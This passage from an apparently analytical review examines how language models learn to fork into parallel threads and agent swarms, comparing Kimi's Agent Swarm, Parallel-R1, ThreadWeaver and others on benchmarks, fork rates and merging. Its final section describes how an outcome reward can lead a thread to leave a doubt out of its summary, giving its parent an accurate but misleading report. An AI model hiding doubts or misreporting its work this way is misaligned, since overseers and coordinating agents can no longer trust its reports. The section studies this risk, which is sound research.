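At the time, the swarm scored slightly higher on BrowseComp than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro (77.9%) and higher on WideSearch than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (76.2%). The 16.7-point gain on Swarm Bench is harder to interpret because Moonshot designed that test to reward dividing up the work.

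On BrowseComp, the test setup forced the orchestrator to delegate, because it could take only 15 steps itself while each subagent could take 100. Heavy use of subagents on this test is therefore not evidence that the model had learned to favor forking. WideSearch is more informative because it allowed the orchestrator and each subagent 100 steps.

The swarm could also do far more work than one agent. On BrowseComp, ten subagents could make up to 1,000 tool calls between them. The report doesn't give total tool calls or tokens for either setup, so its results don't show whether the swarm used them more efficiently. According to Moonshot's help page, a swarm task costs several times as much as an ordinary agent task.

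The Kimi Team compared how long a single agent and the swarm took to reach a given score on WideSearch. The swarm was three times as fast at reaching 30% and 4.5 times as fast at reaching 70%. Between those two scores, the single agent's time rose from about 1.8 to more than 7.0 in the report's relative units, and the swarm's rose from 0.6 to 1.6. The team call the swarm's time nearly constant, although it grew 2.7-fold, compared with about fourfold for the single agent.

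It isn't clear whether Moonshot measured these times or calculated them from step counts. The report presents them as execution time, but the launch post describes the same range as a reduction in critical steps that translates into a clock-time speedup of up to 4.5 times. If Moonshot converted steps into time, the figure leaves out slow web pages and any delay when many subagents compete for the same hardware. The launch post also mentions an 80% cut in running time from internal evaluations. An 80% cut would make the swarm five times as fast, so the 80% may be a rounded version of the 4.5-fold figure, which corresponds to a 78% cut.

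### How much of the gain is context management

On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 17.8 points higher than a single agent that often ran out of context before finishing. K2.5 has a context window of about 256,000 tokens, and without context management, any run that exceeded it counted as a failure. If a question took 40 page visits and each page added 10,000 tokens, a single agent would need 400,000 tokens and would fail. If ten subagents split the visits evenly, each would read only 40,000 tokens, and the orchestrator would read ten short messages.

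A much simpler method also avoids this failure. With the "discard-all" strategy, which Moonshot took from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, a single agent drops all its history whenever the context reaches a set size, then carries on. This raised K2.5's score from 60.6% to 74.9% without any forking, which is 80% of Agent Swarm's 17.8-point gain.

That doesn't mean context management accounts for exactly 80% of the swarm's advantage, because the two methods may help on different questions. But the relevant baseline is an agent that can continue when its window fills up, and the swarm beats that baseline by 3.5 points. Both scores come from single runs. Discard-all is also crude, since the agent loses its useful findings along with everything else. An agent that kept good notes might close more of the gap.

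The Kimi Team presents the swarm as a form of context management, which they call context sharding. Each subagent keeps the details of its own subtask, and only the relevant results reach the orchestrator. They argue that this preserves more than deleting or compressing a single agent's history once it grows too long. On BrowseComp, the swarm was more accurate than discard-all and needed fewer critical steps, about 40% fewer according to the help page.

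Running the subagents in parallel explains the shorter wait, but it can't explain the higher accuracy. Subagents in the same group don't read one another's work, so they would return much the same messages if they ran one after another. The accuracy gain must come from the separate contexts, the additional tool calls, or the way the orchestrator divides the question. Comparing a swarm that runs its subagents in sequence with a single agent that keeps good notes and makes the same total number of tool calls would show how much the orchestrator's plan contributes.

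WideSearch has no such baseline for K2.5, because the single agent ran without context management. Later results suggest context management could matter there too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* launch post reports 80.8% for a single agent that keeps only the latest tool results once its context grows too long. This is higher than the K2.5 swarm's 79.0%, though K2.6 is also a better model.

### From K2.5 to K3

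Moonshot released K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and raised the swarm's limits from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. If the steps are divided evenly, each subagent in a full swarm gets about 13, down from 15. The K2.6 post describes the new limits and the tasks they make possible, but not how Moonshot trained the orchestrator to manage three times as many subagents.

K2.6 also introduced Claw Groups, an experimental feature in which the model coordinates agents that users supply. These agents can run on any device and use any model, and people can also take part. If an agent fails or stalls, the coordinator reassigns its task. This goes well beyond a model forking itself, because the coordinator may assign work to systems it never encountered in training.

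In July 2026, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with a context window of one million tokens. The scores that Moonshot has published for BrowseComp show how a longer window changes the case for a swarm:

| Model | One agent, no context management | One agent with context management | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5 | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| K2.6 | – | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| K3 | 90.4% | 91.2% | – |

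The swarm beat a single agent with context management by 3.5 points with K2.5 and 3.1 points with K2.6, making 14% to 18% fewer errors in each case. Because the two results are similar, the small advantage is more likely to be real than luck.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) launch post reports no swarm score for BrowseComp. A single K3 agent reached 90.4% without context management, four points above the K2.6 swarm, and compressing the context at 300,000 tokens added less than a point. K3 is also a stronger model, so its longer context window explains only part of the improvement. A swarm can add less accuracy on BrowseComp once one agent can hold most searches in its own context, but its advantage in waiting time doesn't depend on the size of the window.

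Agent Swarm now runs on K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* product page, which still names PARL as the training method. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes K3's training more generally, mentioning reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks. Diogenes's notes on the report, also titled *Kimi K3*, describe nine models trained by reinforcement learning for different domains and levels of effort, which Moonshot then distilled into one by training a single model to reproduce their behavior. If one of the nine had learned to orchestrate, distillation could have passed the skill on, but neither description shows whether that happened.

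The product page also overstates some of the older results. It gives a speedup of about 4.5 times for tasks in general, but in the K2.5 report that was the largest speedup at any target score on a single test. The page applies the figure to the current swarm, although it runs on a different model with three times as many subagents. The page also says that the swarm raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 15.9% to 33.3%, without explaining why these figures are so far below the 60.6% and 78.4% in the report.

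Moonshot AI's showcase tasks demonstrate scale better than they demonstrate planning. In *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*, 100 subagents look for the leading creators in 100 YouTube niches, but the user's request already divides the task by niche. The same is true of collecting 200 essays or continuing a novel in 20 literary styles. Such requests are common enough to make the product useful, but they don't test whether the orchestrator can find a good division that isn't already in the prompt.

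The promotional post also claims that a swarm structurally avoids groupthink. Isolation stops subagents from copying one another, but it didn't prevent near-identical reasoning in most of the thread pairs that Qian and colleagues examined. A "skeptical investor" and a "senior product manager" with the same weights may raise different objections to a business plan and still rely on the same false assumption.

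### Swarms at other companies

Google offers similar features in Antigravity, its programming environment. The documentation for *Swarm (/swarm)* describes named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. These agents can exchange information before a join, whereas Kimi's subagents report only to the orchestrator. A shared board could prevent duplicate work, but it could also spread one agent's mistake to the others.

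A second command, /teamwork, relies heavily on outside checks. KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026) reports that several agents try solutions in parallel, and automatic checkers that Google calls falsifiers test which ones work. A falsifier can be a test suite, a simulator or the proof checker Lean. When agents rewrite a large program, the new version must pass the original tests, which the agents cannot edit. This standard is stricter than Moonshot's reward for finished subtasks, but it only works for tasks whose results a program can check. *Boost deep reasoning (/boost)* describes another Google command, /boost, which uses multi-agent reasoning loops for difficult bugs and algorithms.

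These descriptions cover how the agents run and how Google checks their results. They fit a model that learned to fork through reinforcement learning and an ordinary model following a fixed program equally well, so they are not evidence that Google trains its models to fork. There seems to be no public account of whether the model in OpenAI's large multi-agent runs learned to divide the work or engineers set the division in advance.

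## What the models learn about when and how widely to fork

Most of the papers report how often the trained model forks or how many threads it uses. The table compares the systems, except for Multiverse, which is omitted because it used no reinforcement learning. Gains and losses are in percentage points relative to a serial model unless the cell lists another baseline. A dash means no figure is available.

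| System and base model | Reward for forking | Fork rate | Width | Effect on accuracy | Effect on latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APR, 228 million parameters, no pretraining | None | – | 8.2 children per puzzle, up from 6.1 | 83.4% against 60.0%, same window | 75.2% against 57.3% correct in 5 seconds |
| Parallel-R1, isolated, Qwen3-4B-Base | None | 13.6% | Two or more | +2.0 | Not the aim |
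| The same, alternating reward | Bonus in 2 of every 10 steps | 63.0% | Two or more | +1.7 | Not the aim |
| Qian and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | Bonus in 2 of every 10 steps | About 65% | Two, fixed | +1.8 | Not the aim |
| NPR, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None, but training drops answers outside the format | 100% | – | +3.0 | 4.6 times the tokens per second |
| ThreadWeaver, Qwen3-8B | Small bonus for overlap | 85.2% | Usually two or three per fork | −0.3 | 1.14 times as fast |
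| AsyncThink on mathematics, Qwen3-4B | Bonus for busy workers | – | 1.8 of 4 agents active | Level with a vote over four answers | Critical path 28% shorter than the vote's |
| Parason, Qwen3-8B | Bonuses for subtasks or trials | 53.7–98.8% | – | About +3, under different test settings | 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast |
| Kimi K2.5 swarm, about a trillion parameters | Bonus that fades to zero | – | Up to 100 subagents | +3.5 on BrowseComp, against one agent with context management | Up to 4.5 times as fast on WideSearch |

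Readers can't use the table to rank the systems, because the base model accounts for most of the difference in raw scores. Lian and colleagues compare ThreadWeaver's 79.9% on AIME 2024 with 19.4% for Parallel-R1, but ThreadWeaver's base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 76.0% before it learned to fork. The latency column mixes clock time, critical paths and generation speed. The widths aren't comparable either, since APR's figure counts every child in a puzzle and ThreadWeaver's counts the threads in one fork.

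Fork rates also depend on answer length. If a model has a 10% chance of forking in every 1,000 tokens, 19% of its 2,000-token answers will contain at least one fork, compared with 88% of its 20,000-token answers. ThreadWeaver's answers on AIME 2024 are about 21,000 tokens long, and Lian and colleagues note that Parallel-R1's reasoning is much shorter. Length may therefore explain part of the gap between the two models' fork rates.

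Papers define the fork rate differently. Xie and Lian describe NPR's 100% fork rate as the share of tokens that belong to parallel threads, whereas Wu and colleagues measure the rate as a share of answers. NPR could not reach 100% by the token definition, because it writes its plans and takeaways in a single thread.

### Why forking fades in some systems and grows in others

When rewarded only for correct answers, Parallel-R1 stopped forking in most of its answers, while APR started more child threads than before. Xie and Lian suggest three possible causes of the drop in forking: unstable training, a poorly designed reward, or a conflict between parallel structure and what the model learned in pretraining.

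Pretraining on ordinary text, which is sequential, may be part of why some models learn to fork less. APR's model had no such pretraining, and its forking grew. But pretraining alone can't explain why AsyncThink's pretrained base model, trained without a concurrency bonus, came to overlap more of its work on Countdown and less on mathematics, though the two setups also differed in the number of agents.

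Pretrained models also have some ability to divide work before they are trained to fork. A 2025 Stanford project tried to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to fork on Countdown, but the software crashed repeatedly. The project produced a reward curve of about a hundred steps and no comparison with a serial model. Before this training, the model could already split the search, for example by giving children different arithmetic operations to explore. It had more trouble with the parent and child roles. Children tried to start children of their own, and parents kept writing after a fork command. Narrow tasks, such as computing two numbers, led to useless work, while a loose instruction to combine all four numbers often succeeded.

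Noisier credit is another possible explanation. All the threads in an answer share one advantage, so the reward carries less information about each thread as the number of threads grows. But APR and AsyncThink also share one advantage across threads, and their models forked more on Countdown. Noise also doesn't favor fewer forks over more, so it should slow the learning of good forks rather than remove forks altogether.

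A lack of benefit from forking fits the mathematics results better. In Parallel-R1, the versions with fork rates of 13.6% and 63.0% had almost the same average accuracy. If forks don't affect correctness, an outcome reward does not favor them. That alone would let the fork rate drift in either direction, but after the cold start the model forked in nearly all its answers, so the rate had little room to rise. It would fall faster if forks slightly reduced accuracy, for example through the errors that Zheng and colleagues think early forks can introduce.

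Whether parallel work improves accuracy may depend on how much information from one attempt can help with another. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model solved competitive programming problems either by refining one solution repeatedly or by generating several solutions in parallel. Refinement did better at every token budget because each round began with verification feedback on the last attempt, which let the model fix specific errors. Parallel generation took less clock time, and the best results came from combining the two methods, with up to 16 threads of 16 rounds each.

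In Gu and colleagues' experiments, separate attempts did better than sequential ones, probably because the sequential attempts had no verification feedback. When a single thread can check its steps reliably, it has an advantage over isolated threads, and an outcome reward would favor working serially. This evidence is indirect, because the threads in both experiments are whole attempts rather than forks within an answer.

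The context window best explains why forking grew in the number puzzle. An APR model can search beyond its small window only by forking, so more children allowed more search. Before reinforcement learning, Pan and colleagues found accuracy around 10% higher than the serial model's with six children and 20% higher with ten, in the same window. The extra search added little time, because the longest chain of dependent tokens rarely exceeded 2,500. An outcome reward could therefore encourage forking without a bonus for it. When the researchers fixed the number of threads, nearly all the benefit of reinforcement learning disappeared.

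In Parallel-R1, by contrast, the threads' full text returns to the parent's context, so forking frees no space there. The model could write the same text in one thread.

A tight length limit can also encourage a model to fork without encouraging it to run the forks in parallel. AsyncThink's organizer, for example, gains room to write at each join even if it calls its workers one at a time.

The window and the lack of benefit therefore fit the same explanation, that forking grows under an outcome reward when it helps the model get more answers right. Researchers could test this by training the same pretrained model twice on the same mathematics problems, once under a tight window and once under a loose one, with only short summaries returning at the join in both runs. If forking grew under the tight window and faded under the loose one, pretraining and noisy credit could be at most minor causes.

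### Whether forking follows the structure of the problem

An adaptive model would fork more often, and into more threads, when a problem divides well. To test for this, researchers need a measure of the problem's structure that doesn't depend on the model's own forks. They could take serial solutions, mark which steps use the results of earlier ones, and divide each solution's total length by the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. An adaptive model's fork rate and width should rise with this ratio. Difficulty is a poor substitute, because a hard problem may be one long chain and an easy one may be ten separate sums.

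Researchers could also run each problem with the number of threads fixed at one, two and four. If a model adapts the number of threads to the problem, its own choice should do about as well as the best of these settings on each problem, and better overall than any one setting used for all of them.

ThreadWeaver's results on individual problems come closest to such evidence. Among problems that both models answered correctly, the largest speedup over the serial model was 1.21 on AIME 2025, 1.47 on AIME 2024, 3.05 on MATH500 and 3.56 on Minerva Math. Lian and colleagues conclude that the model shortens the critical path on problems that divide well and leaves it about the same length on sequential ones.

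That is plausible, but speedup is an indirect measure of adaptivity. ThreadWeaver can also beat the serial model by writing less, as it did on Minerva, and a model that forked everywhere would still save more time on problems that divide well. The MATH500 figures come from one answer per problem, so some of their spread is due to chance. Comparing fork rates and thread counts between problems with known structures would provide stronger evidence.

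Qian and colleagues interpret a falling fork rate as a sign of selective forking. In their training run, the rate dropped from nearly 100% to about 65% while accuracy rose. But a model that forked at random in 65% of its answers would have the same average, so judging selectivity requires knowing which answers lost their forks. Qian and colleagues' reproduction of Parallel-R1 did fork less often on AIME 2025 than on the easier MATH, but it isn't clear that AIME problems are harder to divide.

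Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes Kimi K2.5 as choosing for itself how to divide a task and how large a team to use. But Moonshot's training tasks and test prompts favored parallel work, so large swarms are weak evidence that the model adapts to the task.

### How much width a task can use

The right number of threads depends on how many steps are ready at the same time. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates agent swarms on tasks in which each step can begin only after the steps it builds on. When an agent runs out of ready steps, a coordinator starts a new agent on another one. Chai fitted the tasks' structure to two real searches, one for a way to train language models and one for a way to train image generators.

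A typical simulated task has about 723 steps in 17 layers. The time per step rises evenly from 1 unit in the top layer to 10 in the deepest, so a chain through all 17 layers takes

17 × (1 + 10) / 2 = 93.5 units

however many agents are available. Under Chai's formula for the size of each layer, all the steps together take roughly 3,000 units. Ignoring random variation, even a swarm with one agent for every step could finish only about 32 times as fast as a single agent.

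The useful width also changes during the task. Only one step is ready at the start, but the layers grow to nearly 90 steps a little over a quarter of the way down, then shrink to three or four at the bottom. A team of 30 agents would have more steps than it could run at once in the wide layers and would be mostly idle near the end.

How much extra agents help also depends on the goal. In simulated tasks of this size, the best result lies 94% of the way down on average. Extra agents can finish more of the shallow steps, but an agent still has to work through the long chain that leads to the best result. Chai's coordinator also has a list of ready steps, whereas a language model has to work out from the problem which steps are independent.

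Coordination reduces the benefit further. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, describes an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which a four-agent swarm needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. If the four agents worked in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time. Ord treats a swarm of n agents as worth n^λ times the tokens of a single agent, so the four-agent result implies 4^λ = 2, or a λ of about 0.5. He estimates more broadly that ten times as many agents are worth three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

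This curve keeps rising, but ever more slowly, while a task like Chai's has a hard limit on speed. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports on 180 agent configurations, in which adding agents often stopped helping and sometimes made results worse when the setup didn't suit the task.

In the small model that Qian and colleagues trained, the limit may come as early as two threads. They compared versions with two and four threads per fork:

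| Test | One attempt, two threads | One attempt, four threads | 16 attempts, two threads | 16 attempts, four threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 18.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 18.1% | 17.5% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 64.4% | 61.9% | 89.9% | 90.4% |

The last two columns give the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. Qian and colleagues conclude that more threads broaden the search but make a single answer less reliable. The figures support the claim about reliability better than the claim about breadth, because four threads raised the share of problems solved by a point or less on two tests and lowered it by two points on the third. Qian and colleagues leave it to future work to train a model that chooses how many threads to use based on the problem and the available computation.

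### Whether the forks come at good points

A model could fork at the right rate and still fork in the wrong places, as Parallel-R1's drift toward late forks suggests. *Fork-Think with Confidence* examines fork position without training a model to fork. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes the first 2,048 tokens of a solution, always choosing the most probable token.
2. At each position, a program averages the log-probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. It treats the position with the lowest average as the one where the model is least confident.
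3. The model writes 32 continuations from that position, and a majority vote over their answers decides the result.

The researchers expected continuations from an uncertain point to be more diverse. They compared the method with 32 separate solutions written from the beginning, using three models on three tests. The method was more accurate in five of the nine comparisons, equally accurate in one and less accurate in three, with differences from −4.8 to +4.0 points.

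The fork's position seemed to matter more. When the researchers grouped the questions by where the fork fell, later forks often did much better than sampling from the beginning. Forks in the first two-fifths of the 2,048 tokens often did worse, although on AIME 2025 the improvement began in the second fifth.

However, each group contains different questions, so the later forks may belong to easier ones. It is also unclear whether low confidence identifies good places to fork. In a test with one model on AIME 2024, forking where the model was *most* confident gave the same accuracy (86.0%) as forking where it was uncertain, and used only about 5% more tokens. Choosing a good position might still help.

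Even the "later" forks here come early in a solution. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, ordinary sampling used 20.2 million tokens for 32 solutions to each of 30 questions, or about 21,000 tokens per solution, so the latest possible fork comes about a tenth of the way through an average solution. The results suggest that a model might benefit from setting up a problem before it forks, but they don't support Parallel-R1's forks after the answer.

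The method also applies only to alternative attempts. Its most common fork points are variables, digits and symbols such as an equals sign, and 83% of the forks on AIME 2024 came during or just after a key reasoning step. A fork halfway through an equation can produce different ways to finish the solution, but it can't divide the work into separate subtasks. A good fork point for subtasks comes after the parent has worked out everything the threads need to share.

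The same kind of experiment would work on a trained model. Researchers could move each fork in its answers earlier or later, then let the model finish from there with the same total number of tokens. If the model has learned where to fork, its original fork positions should give more correct answers or a shorter critical path than the moved ones on the same questions.

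## What the models learn to do at the join

At a join, the parent has to combine the results of several threads into one answer. The amount of the threads' text it can read after the join limits what it can learn from training about merging.

| What the parent can read after the join | Systems |
|---|---|
| Returned messages only | APR, AsyncThink, Kimi swarm (plus any files the subagents save) |
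| The threads' full text | ThreadWeaver, Parason |
| The full text plus a summary | Multiverse, Parallel-R1, NPR |

When child threads return only messages, the parent can't see the reasoning behind them. If two messages conflict, it has to redo the work or start another thread. In APR and AsyncThink, training can teach the child to send what the parent needs and the parent to use it. Kimi's subagents are frozen, so only the orchestrator can improve.

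A parent with the full text of the threads can trace a disagreement to the step where they diverge. But in ThreadWeaver and Parason, the parent continues reasoning after the join, so there is no separate merge text for a designer to reward.

A summary provides that piece of text, but Parallel-R1 and NPR give it the same advantage as the rest of the answer. The parent can also go back to the threads if the summary is poor, so the outcome reward provides little training signal for improving it.

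### Choosing, combining and resolving

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3. The answer is 67, and a parent might reach it in different ways:

- **Choosing:** Three threads attempt the whole question and return 67, 67 and 83. The parent picks one. A majority vote works here, but it would fail if two threads had returned 83.
- **Combining:** The threads count the multiples of 2 (50), of 3 (33) and of 6 (16). The parent works out 50 + 33 − 16. A vote over these numbers would be meaningless.
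- **Resolving a contradiction:** The parent asks why 67 and 83 differ, finds that one thread counted the multiples of 6 twice, and rejects 83 however many threads agree on it.

The natural baseline for choosing among the threads' answers is a vote. Another useful reference is a perfect picker, which is right whenever at least one thread is right. A merge that scores between the two may be choosing well, or it may be solving some problems again itself. A merge that scores higher than the perfect picker must have found correct answers that no thread had.

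Most studies of the merge fix the number of threads and have each one attempt the whole problem, so they reveal little about combining.

### Similar threads and the limits of a vote

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OPE*, argue that the merge is held back by what it receives. Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a question Q with answer Y, the information in N threads is a sum:

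I(P₁, …, P_N; Y | Q) = Σᵢ I(Pᵢ; Y | P₁, …, Pᵢ₋₁, Q)

Each term is what thread i adds to the threads before it. On a hard problem, a model tends to repeat the same few mistakes, so the later terms shrink toward zero. Guo and colleagues call this mutual information saturation. (Their derivation treats Y as fixed by the question, which strictly makes every term zero. The argument makes more sense if Y stands for an answer the model is still unsure of.)

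In one test, a seven-billion-parameter model generated 256 solutions to each HMMT 2025 problem. The vote stopped improving after about 20 solutions, while the share of problems with at least one correct solution kept rising. This suggests that the threads had not run out of information, since later solutions solved problems that earlier ones had not, and a better merge could have used those answers.

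Their remedy, Outline-Guided Path Exploration, has Qwen3-8B-Base write four outlines and then one solution for each. Reinforcement learning alternates between the two steps. The outlines earn the average accuracy of 16 solutions, four from each outline, and a solution earns a reward if it is correct. The baseline model had an equal amount of training but wrote its four solutions independently. After training, the averages over six mathematics tests were:

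| How the answer is chosen | Independent threads | Threads with outlines |
|---|---|---|
| One thread at random | 35.5% | 38.5% |
| Majority vote | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Perfect picker | 47.2% | 50.6% |
| Synthesis by Qwen3-8B | 48.8% | 50.8% |

The outlines raised the accuracy of the vote by 3.9 points and that of a single random thread by 2.9. Most of the gain therefore comes from better threads, and only about a point from threads that complement one another. The reward may be the reason, since it depends on average accuracy, and four copies of one reliable outline would get the same reward as four different but equally reliable ones.

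Guo and colleagues did not train the merge. In the last row, an off-the-shelf Qwen3-8B is given the four threads and writes its own answer. It scores at least ten points above the vote and slightly above the perfect picker, so it must have solved some problems itself. On AIME 2024, the synthesis scored 49.2%, well below the 76.0% that Lian and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B alone. The test settings probably differ, but without a run in which Qwen3-8B is given only the question, it isn't clear how much the threads helped.

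### Checking programs

Correct programs rarely match word for word, so in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* the model judges its own work instead of voting. Each thread writes a program, judges it eight times, and revises it unless all eight verdicts are positive. A fixed rule then picks the program with the most positive verdicts across all threads and rounds, with ties going to the earlier round.

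Reinforcement learning covers writing, checking and revising, with a separate reward for each step. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes the tests, and a verdict gets 1 if it is right. This is more precise than assigning one advantage to the whole answer, but all of the training happens within single threads, so the model never learns to compare one thread with another.

The model trained end to end on the whole loop reached a final accuracy of about 61%, against 60% for a model that had learned to write and check separately, a difference of about five problems out of 456. The end-to-end model was worse at writing a single program (34% against 38%), so its gain seems to come from how the steps work together.

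Choosing among the programs remains a weak point. In a test of an early version with eight threads and no revision, at least one program was correct for about 54% of problems, but the rule picked a correct one for only 48%. With one verdict per program instead of eight, that fell to 43%. The study doesn't compare the rule with majority voting, although a form of voting is possible for programs. DeepMind's AlphaCode, for example, ran its programs on the same inputs and grouped those that gave the same outputs.

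### Training the synthesis itself

*HEAVYSKILL* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the merge as a second round of reasoning. A model reads the question and 8 or 16 earlier attempts, shortened and in random order. Its instructions are to compare the reasoning in the attempts, avoid blindly following the majority, and solve the problem again if every attempt looks wrong.

They first tested this without training. These are some of the results on HMMT 2025 with eight attempts:

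| Model | Average attempt | Majority vote | Synthesis | Perfect picker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90.4% | 93.3% | 93.1% | 96.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking | 66.3% | 66.7% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.8% | 73.3% | 60.8% | 83.3% |

Synthesis beat the vote for five of the twelve models on this test, lost for four and tied for three. Some of these gaps are small for a test with 30 problems, but Qwen3-32B scored 12.5 points lower with synthesis than with voting, which shows that an untrained merge can discard good information.

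Wang and colleagues also claim that the best of four syntheses beats the perfect picker in nearly half of their trials. In their main mathematics and science results, this happens only once, for GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT with eight attempts (93.3% against 90.0%).

They then applied reinforcement learning to a seven-billion-parameter model. The attempts came from an earlier experiment and stayed fixed, so training could improve only the merge. They used questions on which at most 62.5% of the attempts were correct. The majority is wrong on many such questions, which makes them a sensible choice for teaching a model to look beyond it. Training on them might also teach the model to overrule correct majorities on easier questions.

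The accuracy of the synthesis rose by about 10% in the first 100 training steps. Training stayed stable with eight attempts, but with 16 the model's output later lost most of its variety, which Wang and colleagues blame on the limited length of text the model can handle. They don't report how accurate a vote over the same attempts would have been, so it's unclear whether synthesis became more accurate than voting.

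One of their findings seems to conflict with the case for varied threads. When they chose attempts from a pool of 256, the most diverse set did no better than a random one, and the best set consisted of attempts that shared the most common answer. The two papers may still be compatible, because outlines produced threads that were more accurate as well as more varied, whereas picking the most unusual attempts from a pool probably brings in more wrong ones.

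### Combining what no agent has alone

Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) describes an experiment in which four agents must combine what they know. The agents share the weights of one small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Each receives a private number from 1 to 99 and can send messages to the others. The team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in order, and every agent gets the same reward, minus a penalty for the tokens the team used.

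Over 75 training updates, the success rate rose from 6.6% to 82.3%, and messages per team rose from 3.48 to 6.28. But the teams generated 37.4% fewer tokens, according to 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report. The trained team solved 26 of 32 new problems. oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary, also reports that untrained teams reached only 37.5% even with eight tries per problem, and used about 103,000 tokens per problem, compared with 8,000 for one try by a trained team.

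The experiment has no fork command, since the software creates all four agents at the start. It also has no matched single-agent test. An agent with one number can't solve the task, and an agent with all four would only have to sort them. Later posts in the series are due to compare teams and single agents on equal budgets, 智东西 reports. So far, the result shows that a very small model can learn to exchange facts and combine them, but not that dividing the work was worthwhile.

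The task comes from *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026), where agents reached 93% after 200 training updates. Training them to imitate successful teams instead gave 35%. Rewarding each agent only for its own answer gave 13%, because agents learned to wait for the others' numbers and many stopped sending their own. A shared reward assigns credit imprecisely, but it gives an agent, or a thread working on a subtask, a reason to send information that only others can use.

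Early in those longer runs, about half the teams had an agent that never sent its number, and most of the rest used direct messages. Partway through, teams switched to broadcasts, which they repeated at first. By the end, about 80% of teams sent one broadcast per agent. That pattern takes four messages, so Hugging Face's 6.28 would fit a run that stopped before teams settled on it.

A second task from Jha and colleagues does allow a matched comparison. Agents search a branching maze for an exit that any of them could find alone. After equal amounts of training, a team of six communicating agents beat six independent agents by about seven points. Messages let the agents claim different branches and report dead ends. Both groups had first learned from demonstrations, and without demonstrations a communicating team of four had no significant advantage.

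### What is known beyond voting

In these experiments, reinforcement learning taught agents to exchange simple facts and improved a model's synthesis of finished attempts. None of the experiments compares a merge trained this way with a majority vote over the same threads. Such a comparison would need to report results separately for questions where most threads are right, where only a minority are, and where none are. A merge that has learned to resolve contradictions should beat the vote on questions where a minority is right, without doing worse where the majority is. Gains on questions where no thread is right would come from solving the problem again, and running the model without the threads would show whether reading them helped.

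There is better evidence that a group can do more than choose among its members' answers, though it doesn't come from a trained join. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) describes teams that learn, from a few dozen problems, strategies for organizing a discussion in which agents exchange, challenge and repair partial reasoning. The teams averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics tests. Always picking the best of the members' separate answers would have given 59.0%, and the strongest member scored 58.7% with the same amount of computation.

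The gains were largest on tests where the team could recognize correct reasoning once a member produced it. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in untrained agents that share a directory. Communication helped when the agents had plenty of computation and clear feedback, but independent agents could do better without a clear measure of progress.

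## Whether a thread's summary matches what the thread did

Experiments on merging measure whether the parent reaches the right answer, which reveals little about the summaries it worked from. A parent can get a problem right despite a misleading summary, or by ignoring the summary altogether. It helps to separate three properties:

- **Accuracy:** The summary contains nothing false about the thread.
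- **Completeness:** It keeps everything in the thread that would change the parent's decision.
- **Influence:** The parent's next steps depend on it.

A summary is accurate if it correctly reports what the thread did, even if the thread made an arithmetic mistake and the summary passes on the wrong result. A complete summary can still be short. It can leave out a page of failed algebra if reading that page wouldn't change what the parent does.

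### An accurate summary that misleads

Suppose a circle has eight points on it, with a straight line joining every pair, and no three lines meet at one point inside the circle. The parent has to find how many regions the lines create, and it starts a thread to work out a general formula.

The thread counts the regions for one to five points and gets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The number doubles each time, so the thread proposes 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n points. It then checks six points. The formula gives 32, but the thread counts only 31, and it runs out of tokens before it can find out why. It could send the parent any of these messages:

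| Message to the parent | Accurate | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| The formula 2ⁿ⁻¹ matches the counts for one to five points. | Yes | No |
| The formula matches up to five points, but the count for six was 31, not 32. | Yes | Yes |
| The formula matches the counts for one to six points. | No | No |

Everything in the top message is true, but a parent thread that uses it will calculate 2⁷ = 128, when the correct answer is 99. If the message had included the failed check, it could have prompted the parent to look for another formula.

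If the parent counts the regions directly and gets 99 whichever message it receives, the message's accuracy and completeness don't affect the answer, though they still matter to a person who reads the log.

### What an outcome reward favors

In APR and AsyncThink, the child writes the message, and training rewards parent and child together for the final result, which reinforces messages that help the parent succeed. In the circle problem, this favors a child that reports the failed check, because the parent then has a chance to avoid the wrong answer it would otherwise give.

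The same reward can also favor hiding a doubt. Suppose a thread's doubtful results are right 80% of the time, but when the thread reports a doubt, the parent starts again and succeeds only 60% of the time. Leaving the doubt out then raises the success rate. The parent could learn to keep a doubtful result when it has nothing better, which would remove the advantage of hiding the doubt. Whether training favors honest messages therefore depends partly on how well the parent responds to reported doubts. If the parent has no tokens left to act on a warning, the reward favors neither reporting the doubt nor hiding it.

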